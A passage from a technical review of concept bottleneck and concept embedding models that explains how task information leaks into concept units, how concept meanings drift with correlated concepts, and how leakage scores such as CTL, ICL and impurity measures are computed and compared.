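A model that also has the sum can do better without identifying each digit separately. If both digits are above 3 and the sum is 12, the first must be 6. If the sum is 10, the first is 6 in one of three possible pairs. The same calculation for all seven values of both digits gives the averages in the first three rows below.

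| Information about the digits | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Whether the digit is above 3 | 0.79 |
| Whether each digit is above 3, and the sum | 0.92 |
| HiCEM without new labels (measured) | 0.86 |
| HiCEM with Concept Splitting (measured) | 0.93 |

The measured 0.93 is almost exactly what the labelled concepts and the answer would give on their own, so it can't establish that the layer separates the digits, though the layer may well do so. The comparison is rough, because the model does not always predict the sum correctly and the measured averages cover only the entries that found a match.

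The same weakness is worse in the shapes, birds and animals, because the class determines every sub-concept. For example, a shape's form, colour and background colour define its class. The kitchens are a better test because a fruit salad contains a random selection of fruit, but knowing the recipe still rules out apples in most images.

### The user study and the one-hot control

Hill and colleagues also split concepts on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The dataset had no list of sub-concepts to compare against, so they named the discovered features automatically with CLIP, an image-text model, and asked 20 people to judge the results. Participants agreed that a sub-concept was an example of its parent concept, or the same thing, in 67.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of answers, compared with 0.9% for random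 images.

People could clearly make sense of many of the names, but the comparison was easy. If a feature named "ships" detected vehicles in general, its images would still show ships more often than random photographs of animals, food and furniture. Comparing its images with random images of other vehicles would be a harder test. The parent concepts also came from a hierarchy of the ImageNet classes, so a feature could be given a good name if it picked out a few of the classes the model had learned to predict. The participants were mostly students and colleagues, along with friends and family of the researchers.

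Another control tests Concept Splitting on its own. On MNIST-ADD, Hill and colleagues replaced the trained vectors with one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 in the position assigned to the true digit. Concept Splitting then recovered the digits almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. The method can therefore find sub-concepts when each has its own component in the vector. The control doesn't show whether a trained Concept Embedding Model gives sub-concepts their own components, because the experimenters assigned them by hand.

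### Splitting the sub-concepts again

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) extend the method to a second level, so that "fruit" can split into "apple" and then "red apple". Their autoencoder has 4,096 main features, each with 512 finer ones that can be active only when the main feature is. They tested it on new kitchen images with five kinds of apple, five kinds of potato and three kinds of pepper.

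The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for the level below. Most of the finer concepts on the prepared list had a match in every run. But a detector that doesn't distinguish colours could also score well. If a fifth of the images had apples, in five equally common colours, a model that detected apples but not their colour would have a ROC-AUC of 0.92 for "green apple", because most images without a green apple have no apple.

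Correcting discovered concepts raised answer accuracy in many cases, but in others it had no effect or lowered accuracy, especially on the kitchens. The researchers suspect that the discovered labels are wrong or biased. That would fit the results, since a feature can match "red apple" well enough to pass the threshold and still differ from it in many images. Entering the true value then gives the label predictor a different input from the one it was trained on.

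### Controls for the class

The most direct way to rule out that a probe relies on the class is to hold the class fixed. On MNIST-ADD, an experimenter could test a probe for "the first digit is 6" only on images where both digits are above 3 and the sum is 10, which leaves the pairs 4 + 6, 5 + 5 and 6 + 4. The probe will score 0.5 on these images if the layer holds only the labelled concepts and the sum, and close to 1 if the layer identifies the digit.

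Testing this on birds requires the crowd workers' original labels for individual photographs, so that a probe has to tell a male scarlet tanager from a female. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the shared species labels in only about 82% of cases. Some of the disagreement is noise, so even a perfect probe would score below 100%.

Altered images avoid much of that noise. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 38,400 generated bird images, each with one attribute that differs from the species' usual appearance. Shown a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown, along with the other standard blue jay attributes. The models tested, including those trained on labels for individual photographs, could not reliably detect the changed attributes. These concepts had labels, so there is little reason to expect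 better results for unlabelled ones.

An experimenter can also blur the part of an image that a concept refers to. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with images of birds, the Concept Embedding Model's probability for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, against about 0.017 when they blurred a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. They did not measure the full vectors. Running a sub-concept probe on the same blurred images would show whether the vectors respond any better.

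### Controls for the prepared list

With thousands of features to choose from, some will match a list of concepts by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this on bird photographs and everyday scenes by matching features from untrained autoencoders. The matches improved as the number of features grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's. Hill and colleagues' control without new labels does not provide this baseline, because it has only as many sub-concepts as survived the matching and therefore far fewer chances of a lucky match.

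*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with baselines whose feature directions or activity patterns were fixed at random values. The baselines scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 when probes used their features. On artificial data with known features, three of the four trained designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

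A good match also needs to be confirmed with images that differ in one attribute. Klotz and colleagues edited bird photographs, for example changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. In one common type of autoencoder, adding features kept improving the match up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Reporting the share of concepts on the prepared list that had no match would also help, since an average over successful matches leaves out the failures.

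None of these controls shows whether the original label predictor uses the sub-concept. On MNIST-ADD, an experimenter could test this by replacing a vector from one image with the corresponding vector from another. Suppose the first image shows 4 and 2, the second shows 6 and 5, and the first image is given the second's first-digit vector. Both first digits are above 3, so neither labelled concept changes. If each vector represents its own digit, the predicted sum should change from 6 to 8. If the vectors instead encode the sums 6 and 11, there is no reason to expect 8.

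## How a concept's meaning drifts or overlaps with others during training

Swapping vectors between images can show what information they carry in a trained model, but not why they came to carry it during training. A unit called "black wings" starts with random weights, so its name initially has no connection to what it computes. The concept loss trains the unit to predict whether black wings are present. In joint training, the task loss also pushes it to encode any other information that helps predict the answer.

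A concept unit's meaning can change during training or differ between two runs on the same data. Even with the same weights, a unit can fail on new images because what it detects no longer coincides with the concept. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Why leaking lowers the loss

Suppose that two equally common species both have black wings, so the concept label is 1 for both, and that the label predictor receives the unit's logit a. When a concept is present, its loss is

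−ln σ(a) = ln(1 + e^(−a)).

This falls as the logit rises but never reaches zero. A logit of 3 costs 0.049 and a logit of 6 costs 0.002.

If the network gives both species a logit of 6, the label predictor can't tell them apart from this unit. The best it can do is to give each a probability of one half, for a task loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the network instead gives one species 3 and the other 6, the average concept loss rises by about 0.023, but the task loss can fall almost to zero. Joint training adds λ times the concept loss to the task loss, so leaking can pay as long as

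0.023 × λ < 0.693,

which means until λ is near 30. Concept accuracy stays at 100% throughout, because both logits round to 1. The λ of 0.01 in the main bird model of Koh and colleagues is far below this limit.

The same code adds less concept loss when the logits are higher. With logits of 6 and 9, the concept losses are 0.0025 and 0.0001, so the average loss is only 0.0012 higher than if both species had a 9, and leaking can reduce the total loss until λ is about 590. Raising both logits by another 3 divides the extra loss by about 20 again, so in this idealised case no finite λ removes the incentive to leak.

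Leakage is harder in real training. If the label predictor receives probabilities instead of logits, it needs very large weights to tell high values apart, and many training methods penalise large weights. Noisy concept labels also limit leakage. If 5% of the photographs of each species wrongly have the label 0, the concept loss is lowest at a logit of about 2.9 and rises again beyond that. Even the pair of logits 3 apart with the lowest concept loss then adds 0.042 to that loss, so using it lowers the total loss only while λ is below about 17. Moving the pair higher adds more. The majority vote within each species removes this kind of noise from the CUB bird labels, so leakage probably adds less to the concept loss there than on labels for individual photographs.

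The same formula suggests that the meaning is likely to shift later in training, once the encoder is confident. The concept loss pushes a logit a upwards with a force of λ(1 − σ(a)), and 1 − σ(a) falls from 0.5 at a logit of 0 to 0.047 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. Early in training, the concept loss therefore strongly affects which images get high values. Later, it barely constrains the exact values, so the task loss can rearrange them.

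### When concepts are missing

The incentive is strongest when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared their errors with those of a label predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in severity grades, with the one-concept errors averaged over the ten concepts.

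| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (λ = 1) | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Label predictor with true values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model with a single concept did almost as well as the one with all ten. Its error hardly depended on which concept it had, ranging from 0.44 to 0.50, while the error using true concept values ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The unit seems to have become mainly an estimate of severity, whichever concept it was named after. The sequential models stayed much closer to the true concepts because the task loss never reached their encoders.

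Mahinpei and colleagues studied what happens to information that a model's concepts leave out. They drew three independent numbers, X, Y and Z, from a normal distribution centred on zero, and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts recorded whether each number was positive, and the label was 1 when at least two of them were. They then removed the concept for Z and jointly trained a model with only the other two.

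When the true values of those two concepts agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on Z, and a predictor given only X and Y has to guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, with a ROC-AUC of 0.875. A label predictor trained on the true values reached both figures. The joint model's accuracy was above 90% and its ROC-AUC was 0.999, so information about Z must have passed through the units named after X and Y.

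The experimenters checked this by using each unit's output to predict whether Z was positive. The ROC-AUC was 0.75 for one unit and 0.74 for the other, although each still predicted its own concept at 0.97 or better. A score of 0.75 is about the highest possible for a unit that ranks every example with a positive X above every example with a negative X. If we pair examples with positive Z with examples with negative Z, half of the pairs agree on X, and the unit can rank all of these correctly. In the other half, X determines the ranking, which is correct half the time, so the maximum is ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

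Labelling the complete set of three concepts reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it. Each unit still predicted the other two concepts with scores of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the concepts were independent in the data. This could be because the units also encoded the final answer. A unit that ranked examples first by its own concept and then by the answer would score 0.625 on each of the other concepts.

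One remedy is to add an unlabelled unit that could learn the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues added one as a third unit, but it did not learn the concept reliably. Its ROC-AUC for Z averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. That average is hard to interpret because nothing determines whether a high value of an unlabelled unit means that the concept is present or absent. A ROC-AUC near 0 means that the unit ranks Z in reverse, which is as informative as a score near 1. The wide spread suggests that some runs ended near each extreme. A user would have to work out after every run what the unit meant and whether its values were reversed. The named units still predicted Z with ROC-AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, lower than before but no better than with the complete list.

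The experimenters also varied λ from 0.001 to 10. The two-unit model stayed above 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1, but larger values noticeably lowered its accuracy. In this experiment, a stronger concept loss limited the leak mainly by removing the accuracy the leak had provided.

### Why decorrelating the units is not enough

Training could force overlapping units apart. Concept whitening, which rotates a layer's axes to line up with concepts and removes the correlations between them, seems well suited to this. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on deciding whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was below 4. They aligned one axis with the concept "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out the third concept, "is 3".

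Most runs aligned only one of the two axes well, so the experimenters analysed a run in which both had a ROC-AUC above 0.9. This run also passed the other checks that the inventors of concept whitening had proposed. The experimenters then trained a small network to recognise each concept from the output of a single axis. The network was more than 95% accurate for all three concepts from any axis, even one aligned with a different concept. This is a large improvement on always answering "no", which would be right about 83% of the time because each digit makes up about a sixth of the images.

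Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. Suppose u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v = u². Their correlation is zero because v is 1 at both ends of u's range. But u determines v, so the two share all 0.92 bits of information in v.

The other reason is specific to image networks, where each "axis" outputs a small grid of numbers, one for each area of the image. The alignment and the usual checks reduce this grid to one number, while later layers may use the whole grid. A grid aligned with "is 1" can have a high average for images of a 1 and still show the outline of a 2 or 3. In this network, the remaining layers only averaged each grid before applying the final weights, so the answer may have used less of the shared information than the test network could find.

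The final weights were still misleading. The concepts "is 1" and "is 2" matter equally to the task, but the first axis had a weight of 0.874 and the second had a weight of 0.056, so someone reading them would conclude that whether a digit was a 2 hardly affected the model's output.

### Raising λ, and what happens in concept vectors

In scalar models, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage generally falls as λ rises, but does not vanish and can rise again when λ is high. This fits the calculation with two species, in which a larger λ makes leakage less advantageous without ruling it out. Even a very high λ only brings joint training close to sequential training, which still leaked in the digit-parity experiment. It is therefore worth trying several values of λ and measuring leakage at each.

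Parisini and colleagues treat task leakage in Concept Embedding Models as part of the design, but they also found that the vectors for one concept cluster by the values of other concepts as well as by class. For example, if the vectors for "black wings" form separate groups for birds with red and yellow bellies, a label predictor could still use the belly colour encoded in those vectors after a user has corrected the belly-colour concept.

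Counterintuitively, this inter-concept leakage grows with the weight on the concept loss. This is probably because stronger supervision makes the network's hidden values more informative about every concept, and the network computes all the concept vectors from those values. Information about belly colour then becomes easier to detect in the vector for "black wings", and the concept loss does not penalise this.

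When a user corrects a concept, the vector passed to the label predictor may still reflect the encoder's mistake. The model computes the concept's probability from its "present" and "absent" vectors, c⁺ and c⁻, so together these vectors must contain the encoder's prediction of whether the concept is present. If the encoder wrongly predicts that a bird's wings are not black, the user's correction makes the model use the c⁺ that the encoder produced for that bird. This vector may differ systematically from the c⁺ of birds whose black wings were predicted correctly, and the difference can affect the predicted label.

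Parisini and colleagues use the term "alignment leakage" for a fault in how the vectors line up with the concept's value. They found it on CUB and on a version of TabularToy, an artificial tabular dataset, with correlated concepts. They did not find it on skin lesion images (HAM10K) or on versions of two artificial image datasets (dSprites and 3dshapes) without such correlations. Many CUB concepts are also correlated, so correlation is a plausible cause, but five datasets are too few to establish it.

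Vectors also leaked more information than scalars in the robot experiment. Skirzyński and colleagues compared models trained on the incomplete concept list, using scores that are zero when the predicted concepts contain no information beyond their true values.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |

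ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors, has the highest scores even though the task loss never changes its concept vectors. The incentive in joint training therefore can't be the whole explanation. These scores come from one training run, so the ranking could change with another.

### Accurate concepts from the wrong part of the image

A concept unit can also detect the wrong thing without carrying any extra information. Suppose a unit for "black tail" always outputs the right value on ordinary photographs, but computes it from the bird's head. Nobody would notice from those photographs that the unit detects something other than a black tail.

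Margeloiu and colleagues looked for drift in concept meaning using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit's output. On bird photographs, the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour largely missed the legs. This happened in both independently and jointly trained models, so the task loss is not the cause. But the researchers warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models.

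Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They blacked out either the part of the image that a concept refers to or a part that belongs to another concept, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. The artificial images in the table contain triangles and squares at fixed positions, and the everyday scenes come from the COCO photograph collection.

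| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own part is covered | Change when another part is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Scalar | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Vector | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Scalar | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | Vector | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Artificial shapes | Scalar | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | Vector | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a blacked-out tail, apparently from the rest of the bird. This can work on CUB because the species determines every concept label. The scalar model relied more on the right part of the image in everyday scenes, and clearly did so on the artificial shapes, where the shape in one position gives no information about the others. Surprisingly, the vector model did not, although it predicted concepts from the same independent shapes.

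Raman and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region. On the artificial shapes, these changes could move the scalar model's predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more vulnerable even when the number of weights stayed the same. The vector model scored 0.724 on this test and the scalar model scored 1.000, which reverses their ranking on the covering test. The search can produce images that a camera would never record, so the covering test is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

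The search is still useful for following a network through training. When Raman and colleagues trained for 5 to 50 passes through the data, concept accuracy rose, but so did the predictions' sensitivity to changes outside each concept's region of the image. After 30 passes, the concepts were perfectly accurate, yet such changes could move the predictions by at least 0.9. Stopping earlier reduced this sensitivity but also lowered accuracy.

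Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage, and the two have different remedies. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) addresses the first by deriving each concept from the image regions most relevant to it. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the exact value of a unit that depends only on the wings could still encode the species.

### Correlated concepts

Correlation between concepts explains much of this behaviour. If cherries are the only red fruit and the only circular fruit in the training images, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" have identical labels. A unit trained to predict "red fruit" can then detect shape instead of colour with no increase in loss.

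The correlation need not be perfect, because several weak clues can stand in for a concept. Raman and colleagues give a bound for a predictor that receives only other concepts. Suppose that s different concept values each occur with a probability of at least β, and that each implies the missing concept's value with a probability of at least 1 − α. The predictor's error can then be as low as

α + (1 − β)^s.

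The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if they occur independently. With α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and six clues, the bound is 0.02 + 0.016, or 3.6%. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got 3.4% of concepts wrong, so an error rate that low does not by itself show that the encoder detects each concept directly.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) measured the effect directly in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They generated pictures containing two to four solid shapes chosen from six kinds, made two of the kinds always appear together in the training pictures, and tested the encoder on pictures without that correlation.

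| Shapes always together in training | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% | None |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% | None |

In the first two rows, the encoder learned the shape that was easier to recognise and used it as a substitute for the other. A torus (a ring) is more distinctive than an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). In the last two rows, accuracy fell for both concepts. It also fell for shapes outside the pair, probably because similar shapes share features. If the network never learns the features of a cube, it lacks some that it would use to recognise a cylinder. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 18 points in the second row,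 which supports this explanation.

With the full training set, the icosphere's accuracy began to fall only at a correlation of about 0.9. If each of two concepts is present in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that their labels differ in 5% of images, or about 500 in 10,000. That was roughly enough for the model to learn to tell the concepts apart. With less training data, there were fewer images with differing labels, and accuracy began to fall at lower correlations. Giving those images more weight in the loss raised the icosphere's accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

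Probes may be more sensitive to correlation between concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that they recover known concepts consistently when the correlation between two concepts in the training data is 0.5 or less, but do worse above that. The two studies use different data and measures, so neither threshold is a safe limit for a new task.

An ordinary test set usually has the same correlations between concepts as the training set, so testing on it doesn't reveal when a model relies on them. Heidemann and colleagues suggest splitting the test set for each pair of concepts, then comparing accuracy on images where both are present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one is present. On bird images, accuracy was lower in the second group when the two concepts were strongly correlated, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. The researchers also edited the bill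 out of a bird photograph, and the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape.

A trained model's weights do not change when it is applied to new data, so the unit for "icosphere" detected a torus from the start. This becomes visible only in a picture that contains one shape without the other. Explicitly representing the dependence between concepts need not cause leakage, however. Park found no sign of leakage in the hard model with hidden groups, which is designed to use the typical combinations of concepts.

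### Whether separate runs hide the same information

If leakage were an arbitrary code, two separately trained networks should use different codes. A builder could then detect or disrupt the leakage by feeding one network's concept values to the other's label predictor, which could use the concepts but not the code.

Informal experiments on the bird photographs suggest that this would often fail. When two jointly trained networks started from the same pretrained weights, either label predictor worked almost as well with the other network's concept values as with its own. A label predictor from a sequential model, which had never received values from a joint encoder, even did better with those values than with its own encoder's. The joint encoders had apparently changed when a concept switches on in ways that fit its ordinary use, rather than in ways that only their own label predictors could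 use. The extra information also tended to go into concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. This agrees with the calculation for two species, because an encoder can predict such a concept with high confidence and then vary its logit with little increase in the concept loss.

The agreement weakened when the two networks had very different values of λ, and it largely disappeared when the networks started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The randomly initialized networks were also much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. A small classifier could usually identify which of two encoders had produced a list of concept values, so the codes were similar but not identical. These results all come from one dataset and closely related networks.

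Other evidence points to larger differences between models. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* reports that the concept representations in leading models lack stability and robustness. Heidemann and colleagues trained five traffic-sign models from different starting points. When they erased the digit 2 from a sign, the predictions for "number 2" varied widely between the models, which suggests that some relied on the digit and others on something else. Margeloiu and colleagues compared which concepts mattered for each bird species in a joint and a sequential model. The two patterns had almost nothing in common, with an R² of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, that comparison is between training methods, not repeated runs.

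These results are compatible, because two networks can place similar extra information in the same units and still differ in which pixels they use or how much weight they give each concept. A systematic comparison would need many models with nearly equal accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds such a collection by keeping models within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's accuracy on both concepts and answers. It then compares the models' concept predictions and which concepts each model relies on most. Exchanging label predictors between models in such a collection, trained from several different pretrained networks, would show how much the hidden information depends on the data and how much on the starting weights.

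## Measuring what each concept representation carries

Exchanging label predictors requires many trained models, and most builders have only one or two. They can still measure how much extra information a concept layer holds and test whether the label predictor depends on it. The measurements that take the least work should come first, since they sometimes make it unnecessary to estimate information in bits.

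### Why concept accuracy is not enough

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models with indistinguishable scores on ordinary tests. The last column of the table gives the intervention score (explained below), which is zero when a model uses true concept values as well as it should.

| Dataset | Model | Concepts right | Answers right | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
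| | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models predict every concept and every label correctly. When the experimenters replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the second's fell to about 33%. The second model's label predictor had learned to use the exact probabilities, and replacing them with 0 or 1 removed the information it relied on.

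High concept accuracy can also be easy to reach. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of model on three image collections. One, PartImageNet, has 158 classes and 40 concepts for visible parts, such as "quadruped head" or "car side mirror". All six models got 98% or 99% of these concepts right. But an average training image shows only about three of the 40 parts, so always answering "absent" would be right about 92% of the time.

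| Dataset | Hard models | Soft and vector models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

The table gives the accuracy of the final answers. On PartImageNet, a label predictor trained on the true concepts reaches about 12%, so roughly 60 percentage points of the soft and vector models' accuracy come from information that the concept labels do not contain. This gap shows leakage without a dedicated leakage score. The same comparison cannot reveal leakage on the bird dataset, because the true concepts there already identify the species.

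### Intervention curves and the intervention score

An intervention curve plots the accuracy of a model's label predictions as an experimenter replaces its predicted concepts with their true values, one at a time. If accuracy falls, the label predictor was relying on something in the predicted concepts that the true values lack.

The shape of the curve depends on the order of the corrections and on who makes them. In one of Park's tests on CUB, a model reached 87.9% after five corrections when the most uncertain concepts came first, and 76.1% when the order was random. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model on the robot pictures. Each got about 80% of the concepts right, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether the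 robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

The intervention score avoids the choice of order by using only the end of the curve, where every concept has its true value:

S = A_ref − A_own.

A_own is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on the true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of a predictor of the same design trained on true concepts from the start. Subtracting A_own from A_ref avoids penalising a model for an incomplete concept list or an overly simple label predictor. For a model that passes logits to its label predictor, the score also depends on which numbers the experimenter uses for "present" and "absent".

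Parisini and colleagues conclude that in scalar models a bad score is reliable evidence of leakage, but a good score does not rule it out. In Concept Embedding Models, the score can be zero even when leakage is severe, because correcting a concept selects its "present" or "absent" vector, and both may hold plenty of information about the answer.

A curve can also fall because the true values and the model's concepts mean different things, which is likely when a machine has labelled the training images. Skirzyński and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding never switches a concept between present and absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from the rounding itself.

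In this test on robot models with concepts labelled by CLIP, entering all the true values lowered the scalar model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Entering the models' own answers lowered accuracy by about as much. The label predictors had depended on the exact scores. With the human-style concept lists, every kind of model gained more accuracy from the true values than from its own answers.

The rounding test needs no concept labels, so it is worth running on any model. However, rounding removes genuine uncertainty about a concept along with leaked information, and some people would not count that uncertainty as leakage. Rounding also does not remove information carried by wrong binary values.

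### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage as scores

Interventions measure what happens to accuracy. They do not say which concept carries the extra information or what it is about. Parisini and colleagues therefore defined two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, compares what a learned concept ĉᵢ and its true label cᵢ each reveal about the answer y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

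Dividing by the entropy of the answer keeps the score between 0 and 1. The model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

Take the four equally likely species from earlier, whose entropy is 2 bits. The true label for "black wings" carries 1 bit about the species, and the learned value, which separates the two black-winged species, carries 1.5. The score is

CTL = 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

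The inter-concept leakage score, or ICL, makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The second term matters because real concepts are related. A bird with a blue crown usually has a blue forehead, and a model should not be penalized for learning this.

Suppose "black wings" and "red belly" are independent and each is present in half the images. The second term is then zero. If the unit for "red belly" outputs only its own label, and the unit for "black wings" has four output values, one for each combination of the two concepts, the units share 1 bit. Their entropies are 1 and 2 bits, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

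Both scores are available for each concept, so a user can use them to identify which concepts are risky to correct. In the two dSprites models from the first table, one concept leaked about equally in both, while others leaked more in one model than the other.

### What an average over concepts can hide

The CTL can be small even when the total leakage is large. With 158 equally common classes, the entropy of the answer is 7.3 bits. If each of 40 concepts leaked 0.1 bits, the CTL would be only 0.1/7.3, or about 0.014. If the leaked pieces were independent, they would total 4 bits, enough to pick one class out of 16.

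CTL also measures a net change. The rules of mutual information give

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ).

The first term on the right is the information the learned value adds about the answer once the true label is known, and the second is the information it has lost. These can cancel. Suppose a unit named "black wings" outputs 0.9 for one black-winged species and one without black wings, and 0.1 for the other two. It carries 1 bit about the species, just as the true label does, so its CTL is zero even though its output is unrelated to whether a species has black wings. Concept accuracy would show the problem in this case, because it would be only 50%.

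Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate only the gain, I(y; ĉ | c), for all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts. A classifier's average loss, −log p(correct answer), approximates the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the difference between the two losses approximates the leakage. In the four-species example, the losses would be 1 bit and 0.5 bits, so the leakage would be 0.5 bits.

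The test of the method used artificial data in which some input features determined the true concepts and the others leaked into the learned values. The estimate should fall as more of the features determine the true concepts, and it did in almost every setting. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave steadier results than a random forest or a small neural network. The experiment checks whether the estimates move in the right direction, but not whether the number of bits is right.

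Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Each loss tends to overestimate the uncertainty it is used to measure, and if the overestimate is larger for the classifier with more inputs, the difference between the two losses can fall below zero. Makonnen and colleagues correct the classifiers' overconfidence before computing the losses, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

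On the full CUB dataset, the method gives a leakage of zero for every possible model, because the true concepts determine the species and leave no uncertainty for the learned values to reduce. Single concepts can still have a positive CTL.

### Impurity scores and concept alignment

Older scores use probes or clusters instead of mutual information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the oracle impurity score in 2023. It uses a grid of small networks, in which the one in row i and column j predicts the true label of concept j from the representation of concept i. The entry πᵢⱼ is that network's ROC-AUC. A second grid does the same with true labels in place of the learned representations, and the score measures the distance between the grids:

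OIS = (2/k) √(Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ(learned) − πᵢⱼ(true))²).

For instance, with three independent concepts, every off-diagonal entry of the true grid is 0.5. If every off-diagonal entry of the learned grid is 0.65 and the diagonals agree, the score is (2/3) × √(6 × 0.15²), or about 0.24.

Computing the grid requires training many networks, 12,432 for 112 bird concepts. The grid leaves out the final answer, so it can detect task leakage only indirectly. Parisini and colleagues also found that the score varies a lot between repeated runs on the same model, and that it is well above zero for hard models, whose CTL and ICL are close to zero. This may be partly because the formula squares each difference, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. A typical error of 0.05 in each entry gives a score of 0.10 even with no leakage.

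The niche impurity score is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread across several other units. To compute it, one removes the units most closely tied to the concept and measures how well a predictor can recover the concept from the rest. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 means that the remaining units carry no information about the concept. But true concepts also predict each other. One can usually guess a bird's species from most of its other attributes, and then the missing attribute from the species, so a high score need not indicate a fault. Parisini and colleagues found high scores for hard models on every dataset they tried. When they compared pairs of models, the leakier model scored lower, although it should have scored higher.

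Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' concept alignment score, from 2022, groups images whose representations of a concept are similar and measures how much the group reveals about the concept's label:

1 − H(c | group)/H(c).

The score averages this measure over concepts and over different numbers of groups. If half the images have a concept and each of two groups is 90% pure, the result is 1 − 0.47/1 = 0.53. A representation scores higher for containing the concept, and containing anything else does not lower its score. On CUB, groups that each held a single species would score a perfect 1. This is why an ordinary network trained only on species could score 82%, close to the models with a concept layer.

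### Which scores predict the effect of interventions

Parisini and colleagues trained scalar models with many values of λ and measured the correlation between each score and the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together exactly.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
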